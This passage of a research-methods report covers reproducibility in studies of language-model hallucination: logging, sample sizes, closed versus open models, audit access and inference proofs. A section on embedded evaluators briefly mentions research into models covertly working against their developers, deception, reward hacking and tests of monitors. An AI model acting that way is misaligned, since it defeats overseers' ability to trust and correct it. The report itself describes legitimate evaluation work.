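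| Dates | November 10–12, 2026, with the time of every request | Reanalysis, rerun |
| Questions | All 1,000, with ID numbers, reference answers and the sources of those answers | All three |
| Prompts | The complete system prompt and question template, character for character | Rerun, replication |
| Settings | High effort, a limit of 2,000 tokens, temperature not adjustable; all known defaults | Rerun, replication |
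| Raw replies | The whole response to every request, including its ID, the model name, the reason it stopped and the token count | Reanalysis |
| Refusals and errors | Every filter refusal, timeout and cut-off reply, with the question's ID | Reanalysis |
| Retries | One retry after a timeout or cutoff, none after a refusal; both attempts saved | Reanalysis, rerun |
| Grader | Its name, date, prompt and settings, with its full output and label for every answer; human labels for 200 answers | All three |
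| Exclusions | Three questions with faulty reference answers, with the reason and the date of the decision | Reanalysis, replication |
| Code | The exact scripts for requests, grading and analysis, and the version of every software library | Reanalysis, rerun |

A team running its own copy of an open-weight model would also record the hardware, precision and inference software.

The table includes rows on errors and retries because how a team handles them can change the hallucination rate. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 first attempts produce a complete answer, of which 90 are hallucinations, and the other 100 replies stop at the token limit. The script asks those 100 questions again and gets 100 complete answers, of which 30 are hallucinations. The hallucination rate among complete answers is 10% if the team counts only first attempts and 12% if it includes the retries. A reader needs both sets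 of replies, not just the final answers, to calculate both rates.

If a study records exactly when it queried the model, later readers can check whether it overlapped with a fault like those in Anthropic's service in August 2025. Some APIs also return a fingerprint, a code for the configuration that produced the reply. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) write in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* that OpenAI's fingerprint helps detect a change, but researchers can't use it to request the old configuration.

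### What remains after the model is gone

Once the provider shuts down "model-x-2026-11-02", nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. The prompts, settings and request scripts remain useful for replicating it on another model, but only the raw replies still show what the retired model did, and no one can regenerate them if the team did not save them. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since 1,000 records as detailed as those of Rover and colleagues would take about 4 megabytes.

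*Beating the Style Detector* (2026) reanalyzed another team's study of writing style using only its released logs. It recovered one correlation exactly, at 0.244, and confirmed the direction of all seven effects that the original team had predicted in advance. Some effects differed in size because the original paper had not fully specified how it averaged similarity scores, and the team had not released its analysis code.

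Summary tables allow a more limited check. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* releases counts and labels for each type of question, so others can verify the overall figures and correlations without running the model or the Gemini grader. To check whether the grader mislabeled certain answers, readers still need the text of those answers.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* tested 11 models in August 2025 and saved their replies. Nine of the model names were dated snapshots, but the other two, including "gemini-2.5-pro", were names that a provider can point to a new version. The researchers warn that the models behind those two names may change. Others may therefore be unable to repeat those tests, but they can still reanalyze the saved replies.

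### How many questions?

A perfect record can still support only a vague conclusion if the test is small. For a hallucination rate *p* measured on *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is about

±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At a hallucination rate of 10%, 500 questions give a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points either way, and halving that margin takes four times as many questions. Only questions in the rate's denominator count toward the sample size, *n*. If the rate is calculated over attempted questions and the model abstains half the time, a team needs to ask 1,000 questions to get 500 attempts.

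Comparing two rates takes many more questions because both are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each of two independent runs needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

Reliably detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 13% takes about 1,770 questions per run. With 500 questions per run, the study would miss the difference about two times out of three.

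Small tests also make it hard to rank detectors. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) compared four detectors on two small models, with 200 questions for each combination. On a Llama model, a simple measure of word overlap came first with an AUROC of 83.6% (95% interval 74.6% to 90.8%), and semantic entropy came last with 69.1% (49.9% to 85.9%). On a Qwen model, semantic entropy came first. The researchers conclude that they can't name a winner on either model. But overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, and a test that compares the detectors on the same answers might find one.

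### Asking both models the same questions

A paired comparison usually needs fewer questions. Both models answer the same set, and the analysis uses the questions on which only one of them hallucinates. If *b* is the number on which only model A hallucinates and *c* the number on which only model B does, McNemar's test calculates

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

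*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* gives a real example, in which a system reviewed 213 prescriptions twice, once on its own and once with added drug information. Reviewers found hallucinations in both versions for 9 prescriptions, only without the added information for 33, and only with it for 1. That gives χ² = 31² / 34 = 28.26, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The share of prescriptions with hallucinations fell from 19.7% to 4.7%. The paired margin of error on that 15-point drop is about 5.0 points, whereas it would be 6.1 points with two separate sets of 213 prescriptions.

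The benefit depends on how often the two models fail on the same questions. The table gives the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of telling 10% from 13%.

| Share of questions on which both models hallucinate | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1.3% (errors are unrelated) | 1,780 |
| 5% | 1,130 |
| 8% | 610 |

A later team can make this comparison with a retired model if the original team released its graded answer to each question. If the original team released only the overall rate, the later team has to treat the two runs as independent and needs far more questions.

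### What repeated runs add

Asking the same questions again measures how much the model's answers vary. It doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having chosen those particular questions. Suppose the hallucination rate is 10% and a third of the variance in individual results comes from the model answering the same question differently each time. The margins of error would be:

| Design | Answers to grade | 95% margin |
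|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, once each | 500 | ±2.6 points |
| 500 questions, five times each | 2,500 | ±2.3 points |
| 2,500 questions, once each | 2,500 | ±1.2 points |

For the same amount of grading, new questions give a better estimate of the rate for all questions of this kind than repeats do. Repeats are still necessary for judging a rerun. In this example, two runs of an unchanged model on the same 500 questions would usually differ by up to 2.1 points, so a rise from 10% to 15% on a rerun is a sign of a change, but a rise to 11.5% is not.

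AUDIOLOGYBENCH asked four models the same case questions ten times. On one question type, 29.7% of answers contradicted the reference, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points between passes. Each pass had only 68 answers, so drawing new cases each time would have given a standard deviation of about 5.5 points even if all 68 answers were independent. The small spread shows that the result is fairly stable on these cases, but it is little evidence of how the models would do on other cases.

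Fixing the seed can hide how much results vary between runs. *HalluScan* (2026) reports one run with a seed of 42 and calculates confidence intervals by resampling the results. Another team may be able to repeat that run exactly, but it doesn't show how much a different seed would change the scores of the detectors that use sampled answers.

Detecting a rare error takes many more repeats than estimating an average. *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia* used one reply per question from free chat products and recommends repeating high-risk questions at least three to five times in future. If a model gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time, five repeats have only a 23% chance of producing one.

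The number of comparisons also matters, because each one adds a chance of a false positive. Amatya and colleagues compared five methods with an untrained model on four datasets, so they applied a standard correction for multiple comparisons and reported the corrected results.

### The costs of release

Publishing a test's questions can spoil the test, and publishing only the replies can still reveal the questions, since models often repeat them. Baltes and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and adding canary strings, unique markers whose appearance in a model's output suggests that the model trained on the file. A team can also publish a hash of the private file on the day of the test. An auditor who is later shown the file can use the hash to confirm that the questions and replies have not changed.

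Protecting private data can make a study harder to check. Baltes and colleagues require researchers to anonymize sensitive logs and mark the parts they changed. But in a hallucination study that tests faithfulness to medical records, removing a date or a dose may remove the evidence a reviewer needs. The team could instead publish the labels and a sample of invented records that shows how the grading works, and let approved reviewers see the originals.

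Hallucinations can also harm the people they are about. Amatya and colleagues released model-written biographies that contain false claims about real people and warned others not to use them as sources. To comply with the licenses of the models they trained, they published adapters, small files that modify a model, instead of the full weights. For a served model, the provider's terms may restrict what a team can publish or what others may do with the replies. Researchers should check the terms before collecting data and save a copy of the version that applied.

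These problems don't justify withholding everything. A team that can't share the questions can usually still publish the prompts, settings, code and a table listing each question's ID, label and any error. Readers can then recompute the rate and run a paired comparison, though they can't check the labels.

### Where the guidelines disagree

Several fields now have reporting guidelines for research that uses large language models, including medicine, with *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026). Two of the most detailed come from software engineering and behavioral science. Baltes and 21 colleagues wrote the software engineering guidelines through repeated discussion and review, and they distinguish what researchers "must" do from what they "should" do. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published the behavioral science checklist,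 GUIDE-LLM, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (July 2026). They had 80 experts vote on each item and required only those with more than two-thirds support.

| Item | Baltes and colleagues | Feuerriegel and colleagues (votes in favor) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and date | Must | Required (100%) |
| Exact prompts | Must | Required (98.8%) |
| Settings the researcher chose | Must | Required (93.8%) |
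| Code | Should | Required (85%) |
| Full replies | Should | Optional (66.2%) |
| Risk that the model trained on the test | Should | Optional (56.2%) |
| Comparison with another model | Should, with an open one | Optional (48.8%) |

The guidelines largely agree on how to describe an experiment but leave the most durable evidence, the model's replies, optional. Full transcripts fell one vote short of being required in GUIDE-LLM. A study could therefore meet every requirement on that checklist and leave no replies to reanalyze once its model is retired. Some experts said informally that they had voted against items they considered valuable because those items did not apply to every kind of study. Baltes and colleagues recommend logs but do not require them, partly because of privacy and confidentiality. Neither reason is a strong one for a hallucination study that uses public factual questions,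 and releasing the replies should be a condition of publishing such a study.

Researchers also disagree about which prompts a study should publish. Baltes and colleagues want all of them published, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. They contrast this with guidelines for research on human–computer interaction, under which the need to report a prompt depends on how central it is to the paper's claims. Publishing all prompts is safer for hallucination research, because a single sentence about admitting ignorance can change how often a model guesses.

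Researchers disagree most about which model to use. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, argue that psychologists should prioritize open models and standardize their reporting. Baltes and colleagues accept studies of commercial models but recommend adding an open one as a baseline. GUIDE-LLM, which McLoughlin also helped to draft, does not prescribe a model, and only 53.8% of its experts voted to make researchers justify their choice. Michaelov and colleagues also recommend such a justification. Later researchers can rerun an open baseline, but they still need the commercial model's saved replies, because the two models may hallucinate on different questions.

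## Which conclusions can a study of a closed model support?

Saved replies show what a closed model wrote, but researchers disagree about what those replies can prove. Michaelov and colleagues set out the case against closed models in March 2026. They conclude that such models are generally ill-suited to science, with some exceptions, because of three problems:

- The versioning problem is that the owner can change or withdraw the model, so later researchers may be unable to study the same system.
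- The credit assignment problem is that a reply comes from the whole service, including any hidden prompt, filter or search tool, so researchers can't tell how much of the result to attribute to the model.
- The information restriction problem is that the owner returns text and at most a few probabilities, while many tests need more.

To test whether a model's text fits the physical world, a researcher can compare the probabilities of chosen words. In an example from Michaelov and colleagues, a camper who forgot her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. The researcher compares the probability of "leaves", which would work, with that of "water", which would not. The model's own first choice might be "clothes", which would not show which of the other two is more probable. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early ones, that returns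 probabilities for words the researcher picks. Asking the model which of two sentences is better is a different task, and earlier research suggests that it favors larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, which are often the closed ones.

Their verdict depends on what the researcher wants to do:

| Research goal | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate one model | Limited and noisy, based on text alone | Enough information |
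| Compare models | Generally unreliable | Enough information |
| Explain a model's inner workings | Impossible for any method that needs internal states | Often enough, but questions about training also need the training data |

Michaelov and colleagues also propose a checklist for authors, who must first state whether any main result depends on a model's behavior generalizing. If so, the authors must show that the system is clearly identified, stable and available for others to test, and that they had enough information for the kind of claim they make. Michaelov and colleagues want reviewers to treat a failure to justify and limit such claims as valid grounds for rejection.

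### "This product invented a citation"

Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for existence proofs, which show only that a system did something at least once. An example would be a chat product recommending a nonexistent article on coke ovens. The claim would stay true after a later update, and because it is about the product, it doesn't matter which component was at fault. The researcher needs the saved reply, its date and evidence that no such article exists. Others may never get the same reply, so they need some reason to trust the record, such as a second witness or a link to the conversation on the provider's site.

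A researcher who finds that a closed product has cited a nonexistent paper can't conclude that the model's weights produced the citation, because a search tool may have found it on an unreliable web page. Showing that a product never invents citations is even harder. If all 300 citations in a sample are real, the true rate of invention could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of citations).

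### "This product errs on 12% of questions"

If a product hallucinates on 120 of 1,000 randomly sampled questions, its estimated rate on all questions of the same kind is 12%, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. This result doesn't support a conclusion about next month, because the researcher sampled questions and not versions of the product. The researcher can therefore write "In mid-November 2026, this product hallucinated on 12% of such questions" if the study also gives the settings, but not "This product hallucinates on 12% of such questions."

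Michaelov and colleagues' checklist is too strict here if it leads reviewers to reject dated measurements. The information restriction problem they describe is also less serious for a hallucination rate than for the pillow test, because the researcher grades the text itself.

The 12% can't be attributed to the model alone, because it is the rate for the whole service, filters included. A company choosing a product wants that rate, but a researcher can't treat it as a measure of what the model knows. The prompt also affects the result. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), who questioned whether GPT-4 had lost ability between two versions, ask whether a test measures something intrinsic to the model or an artifact of the prompt. Researchers can partly answer this by repeating the test with several wordings.

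Dated snapshots reduce the versioning problem but don't remove it. Michaelov and colleagues would accept a served model as stable only if the provider guaranteed the complete system, including decoding and guardrails, but a snapshot mainly fixes the weights. Their caution is reasonable, but Chauvin and colleagues monitored endpoints and found no large changes on OpenAI's and many on those serving open-weight models. The changes on open-weight endpoints also undermine Michaelov and colleagues' suggestion that renting an open-weight model from a hosting company solves the versioning problem.

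A snapshot is also available only for a limited time. According to *Where do old AI models go when they die?* (Caswell, 2026), companies seldom delete retired models, and some keep running out of public view. That doesn't help an outside team that can no longer query them.

### "Model A hallucinates less than model B"

When a study compares two closed models, researchers cannot see inside either system. In *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*, Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard the inclusion criteria of 11 medical reviews and checked the references the models returned. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong.

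| System | References returned | Hallucinated | Rate over references returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 139 | 55 | 39.6% |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 34 | 28.6% |
| Bard | 104 | 95 | 91.4% |

Bard's rate was so much higher that chance can't plausibly explain it. The 11-point gap between the two GPT models is less certain. Even if every reference were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.5 to 22.5 points. References in the same reply probably share errors, which would make the interval wider.

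The study supports the claim that Bard, as Google then served it, hallucinated more references than GPT-4 on these requests. It can't show whether the cause was the model, its instructions or another part of the service. In their checklist, Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers can in principle rank models on a given dataset by their text alone, but they ask for more information before researchers draw wider conclusions. They also warn against comparing a closed product that can search the internet with a language model on its own.

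Researchers can also bias a comparison by testing one side badly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that reported better reasoning after extra training. The gains did not appear, because the papers had understated how well the models did before that training. In a hallucination study, a poorly chosen prompt or a low effort setting could put a rival model at a similar disadvantage.

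### "Hallucination arises from this mechanism"

A study of a closed model can't directly support a claim about the model's internal mechanisms. Using a fixed snapshot doesn't change this, because a snapshot keeps the model from changing but gives researchers no further access to its internals.

The model's behavior can still be evidence against a proposed mechanism. For example, one theory might hold that models hallucinate about facts that were rare in their training data. If a closed model makes as many errors about famous facts as about obscure ones, that result counts against the theory, at least for that model. More errors about obscure facts would fit the theory, but would also fit others that predict the same pattern. The researcher would also be using a fact's rarity on the web as a proxy for its rarity in the training data, which only the company can see.

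Open weights alone are not enough to support claims about training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. For claims about training, Michaelov and colleagues point to models such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers also release the data and intermediate versions.

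### The case for studying commercial models

The best reason to study commercial models is that most people use them. A hospital that wants to know whether ChatGPT invents drug interactions can't find out by testing Llama. Michaelov and colleagues accept this argument for research on how AI affects people, including its harms, as long as researchers state it.

The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The lag depends on the task. Mozilla cites an average of about four months on a general index by the research group Epoch AI, while Barry, also of Epoch, reports a longer lag for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

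These figures measure capability, which is a poor guide to hallucination. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, June 2026), a blog post, quotes hallucination rates from Artificial Analysis, calculated over the questions each model did not answer correctly. Two open-weight models had the lowest and highest rates, GLM-5.2 with 28% and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 94%. Three closed models had rates of 36%, 48% and 86%. A team that wants to know how often a particular commercial model guesses wrongly therefore has to test that model.

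Small open models are an even less certain guide. Much of the white-box research on hallucination uses models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, partly because larger ones are expensive to run. According to *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model needs about 8 gigabytes of memory just to load its weights. At the same precision, GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, would need about 750 gigabytes. Few university departments have a machine with that much memory, so many researchers would have to rent the model from a host and again depend on software they can't see. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024), a survey of researchers, notes that those without technical expertise or computing power mostly rely on closed commercial models.

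Michaelov and colleagues reply that convenience doesn't make an unreliable inference reliable. They also point to publicly funded services in the United States and Europe that give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models. These services help researchers who lack computing power, but a mechanism found in one of those models may still be absent from GPT-6.2 Astra.

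### Who has to justify the choice?

Alexis Palmer, Noah A. Smith and Arthur Spirling argue in a 2024 commentary, *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification*, that researchers may use closed models but should justify the choice. ChemistryViews' *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement* summarizes an earlier column in which Spirling gave some of the reasons: outsiders don't know which documents the models learned from, and companies might change the training data or their business models at any time.

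Smith had also argued, with Anna Rogers and others, that reviewers should not require comparisons with closed models. In *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*, Willison quotes their rule that anything "not open and reasonably reproducible" can't be a required baseline. Palmer later went further than asking for a justification and co-authored the call by McLoughlin and colleagues to prioritize open models.

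*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide for researchers who use language models to estimate how people would rate words, argues that a model's performance may outweigh concerns about openness if the main aim is to publish ratings that match human judgment. In its authors' experience, closed models performed significantly better. But the guide still recommends an open model whenever that model's ratings match people's closely enough.

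This defense works because others can compare the ratings with those of real people without using the model. It also applies to a commercial grader in a hallucination study if the team checks the grader's labels against human ones, but not to a study whose finding is the closed model's behavior, because there is no independent set of right answers about how that model behaves.

*Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* offers a different reason for tolerance. Economists already rely on licensed software and online services they can't inspect, and they have ways to preserve the results. The comparison is fair for saved outputs, but no one outside Anthropic can keep an old version of Claude the way researchers can often keep an old version of a statistics program.

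Requiring researchers to justify their use of closed models is a better rule than banning those models. In hallucination research, testing a commercial product is easy to justify if the aim is to learn about that product, but it is much harder to justify testing only commercial products to explain hallucination in language models in general.

### How long does a finding last?

Even a well-supported finding may soon stop describing the models people use. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, published on November 2, 2026, Queen and Zou tested 50 widely cited findings on 20 closed and open-weight models, which eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026.

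For each finding, Queen and Zou ran the same setup on the newer models and fitted a trend line to the effect by release date. They counted a finding as expired if the line's value on September 30, 2026 was a fifth of the original effect or less. For example, a finding that half of a model's answers contained some error would expire once the trend line fell to 10%.

| Verdict | Findings | Share | Examples |
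|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Fabricated citations, giving up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Invented software packages, hallucinations in niche subjects |
| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Model graders favoring their own text |

The last row matters for hallucination studies that use a model as the grader. Many errors have become rarer, but graders have become more likely to prefer their own output.

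In the best-known case, from 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. When ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, it fabricated 55% of the citations. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely fabricated any, though some other models still do. The 2023 result remains true of GPT-3.5, but it is wrong to quote 55% as the rate for ChatGPT today.

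Fabricated citations still appear in the literature. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 hallucinated citations. This is compatible with the low rates that Queen and Zou found, because many people were using older models in 2025, and even a low rate produces many false citations when enough people use a model. Yin's figure also counts errors that authors failed to remove, so it measures how people use models as well as what the models write.

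The 44% figure also has limits. Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and developers have a strong incentive to fix well-known failures, so less famous kinds of hallucination may last longer. A finding classed as expired can also still hold for individual models, because the classification depends on the trend across all of them.

Publication delays make the problem worse. Turner (2026) remarks in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* that Queen and Zou's results would probably have gone stale during months of peer review. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* that data from Vercel, which hosts software for developers, suggest that most AI traffic runs on models less than two months old. Vercel's customers may switch faster than people who use chat products, but a hallucination rate measured in November could describe a little-used model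 by spring.

Open weights let researchers check old results. Anyone with a copy of Llama 2 can still measure how often it hallucinated in 2023, but they can infer little from that rate about models released this year. To keep a finding current, someone has to repeat the test on new models.

### Testing a commercial and an open-weight model together

A study can pair a dated result about a commercial model that people use with a test of an open-weight model that later researchers can rerun. The team gives both models the same questions and prompts during the same days, uses the same grader and saves all the replies. It also keeps a copy of the open model's weights and a full record of how it ran them.

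Testing an open model alongside the commercial one can help explain why a later result differs. Suppose the commercial model hallucinates on 12% of questions and the open one on 20%. A year later, another team repeats the study. If the open model still scores 20% but the commercial one now scores 16%, the most likely explanation, once the team has ruled out chance, is a change in the commercial service, and the questions and grader are probably not the cause. If both rates have risen, the team should suspect its own procedure first, since the open model's weights can't have changed.

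Subtracting the open model's change from the commercial model's doesn't exactly correct for a change of grader. Suppose neither model has changed, but the original grader, which made no errors, is no longer available, and its replacement catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. The open model's measured rate rises from 20% to 22%, and the commercial model's from 12% to 15.2%. Subtracting the 2-point rise leaves 13.2%, still above the true 12%. Regrading the saved replies from both models with the new grader would show directly how much it changed each rate.

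Testing both kinds of model can also show that a pattern isn't limited to one company's models. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* put the same questions about medical advice that had changed to closed and open-weight models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B, whose training data predated the new guideline, did significantly worse than newer models. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B all scored above 90%. The study attributes the improvement to newer training data, but it had to presume what period each model's data covered. The newer models also differ from the older ones in other ways. For example, Llama 3.3 70B has more than five times as many parameters as Llama 2 13B.

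Researchers can test that explanation further on the open models. They could train one copy of Llama 2 on the new guideline and another on unrelated medical text, then see whether only the first improves on questions about the changed advice. That result would be good evidence about Llama 2 and a reason to expect something similar in GPT-3.5 Turbo. It would not show what happened inside GPT-3.5 Turbo, and it could not explain a difference in hallucination rates between the two models, because their size, data, training and surrounding software may all differ.

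The choice of open model can also change how reliable the commercial one looks. By the June figures from Artificial Analysis, a commercial model with a rate of 48% would look unreliable next to GLM-5.2 and fairly reliable next to DeepSeek V4 Pro. The team should therefore choose the open model before seeing any results and explain the choice.

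## Can companies allow deeper checks without releasing their weights?

A company can show outsiders more than a model's text without publishing the weights. It can let a few evaluators work inside the company, or give every user a narrow kind of evidence, such as a proof of which model produced a reply.

### How much access does an audit need?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that text alone is not enough for an audit, a structured check of a system against stated criteria. Auditors can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs, so their choice of questions shapes the result, and a developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the model. Auditors also can't study an input or output filter separately from the model behind it. With white-box access, they could search for failures more efficiently,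 trace the internal causes and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results. This access matters more than access to the weights for some questions about hallucination, such as whether a wrong figure was in the training text.

A company can allow these checks without handing over the model. Under "de facto white-box" access, as Casper and colleagues call it, auditors could run any process on the model and use every white-box technique the paper lists, but they couldn't copy the parameters.

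Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get. They argue that a system's replies to an auditor's own queries are conclusive evidence of how it behaves, and that other evidence is less so. Black-box tests also expose no trade secrets, cost less than the alternatives, work before launch and don't need rewriting when the developer changes its training methods. But they can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, so Cen and Alur would often add logprobs or evidence from related open models. They think full access to the development process is often unnecessary.

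One proposal treats an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose a company claims that its product hallucinates on at most 10% of a certain kind of question, and an auditor tests it on 1,000 such questions chosen at random. If the auditor presumes that the claim is true, it takes 117 or more hallucinations to reject it. A product with a true rate of exactly 10% would fail this test about 4% of the time, and one with a rate of 13% would fail about 90% of the time. If the company instead has to prove that its rate is below 10%, it needs 84 or fewer hallucinations. With 85 to 116, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends on which presumption was chosen.

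This audit needs only text, which supports Cen and Alur's argument. But the replies are conclusive evidence only about the whole service, including its filters and hidden prompt. An auditor who wants to know whether the company trained on the questions, or why the model gets them wrong, needs the access that Casper and colleagues describe.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues knew of no voluntary outside audit of a leading closed model that went beyond black-box access and limited documentation. Access has since grown, mostly for research on dangerous behavior. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes outside assessments of GPT-5 that covered deception, long autonomous tasks and cyberattacks. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable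 internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This included raw chains of thought, the unedited text of a model's reasoning.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team would get "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

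OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with details from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Planned publication |
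|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Its own researchers and analysis software inside OpenAI | Lessons as the work progresses; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
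| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitors | Versions of the model from that run, its outputs and monitoring records | Independent findings |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, raw reasoning and selected tests | One report |

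OpenAI can ask the assessors to redact confidential information and delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce has editorial control over its report but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI declined. An unredacted version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

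OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. Safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), and Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

None of these arrangements is explicitly about hallucination. Transluce's work on deception comes closest, but a model can hallucinate without any sign that it represents the truth internally, so a test for deception would miss many hallucinations. Companies could extend the arrangements to hallucination fairly easily, since the same access to training data and early versions of a model would help an evaluator find when a false answer first appeared and what the training data contained on the subject.

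### Sound findings that nobody else can repeat

An evaluator with privileged access may have excellent evidence that readers never see. On November 5, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR used its right to disclose the redactions and listed, as far as it could, the important evidence that was missing.

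Outsiders can't reanalyze the redacted evidence or rerun the assessment without the same access, so they have to rely on METR's competence and independence. That may be reasonable, but even experts can read the same material differently, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if they rest on opaque judgment. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement. Hallucination is easier to check because the basic evidence is a question, a reply and a reference answer. An evaluator who tests a released model on public questions could publish all three even if the company redacts everything about training. Readers could then check the hallucination rate, though they would still have to trust the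 evaluator's explanation of it.

A second team with the same access could check the explanation too. For this to be a real test, the second team should choose its own methods before seeing the first team's conclusions. The company would also have to preserve the model, data and logs until the second team had finished.

### What each technical option would establish

Other kinds of access could serve many more researchers than an embedded team can.

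| Option | What outsiders could establish | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshots available until a stated date | Whether the same weights still give a similar hallucination rate | Whether filters or other software changed |
| A public change log | Whether a study overlapped with a known change | Changes that the provider missed or left out |
| Logprobs for researchers | How probable the model found a false answer and its alternatives | Why it preferred the false one |
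| Remote tests of internal states | Which components affect hallucination | Which training text was responsible |
| Evidence of which model replied | Whether the advertised weights produced the answer | Whether the answer is true |

Logprobs would be most useful if researchers could request them for text they choose. For the coke question, they could then compare "24.8" with "28.0" directly, even if the model wrote neither. Remote tests would go further. A researcher could send the company a script that switches off certain components, and get back only the change in the hallucination rate. An outsider could then find out whether GPT-6.2 Astra has anything like the commit-abstain circuit that Nguyen and colleagues found in open models.

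Outside tests for a changed or substituted model give only statistical evidence. A provider can supply stronger evidence, for example with TOPLOC, a method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues introduced in 2025. As the model generates text, the provider's software records the largest values in the model's last hidden states and compresses them into a 258-byte code for every 32 tokens. A checker then runs the finished text through a copy of the model and compares the values, allowing for small rounding differences. Checking is faster than generating the text because the checker can process all the tokens at once. In the original tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. But the checker needs the weights, so for a closed model only the company or an evaluator working inside it could use the method.

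A zero-knowledge proof removes that requirement. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve on November 2. In a system of this kind:

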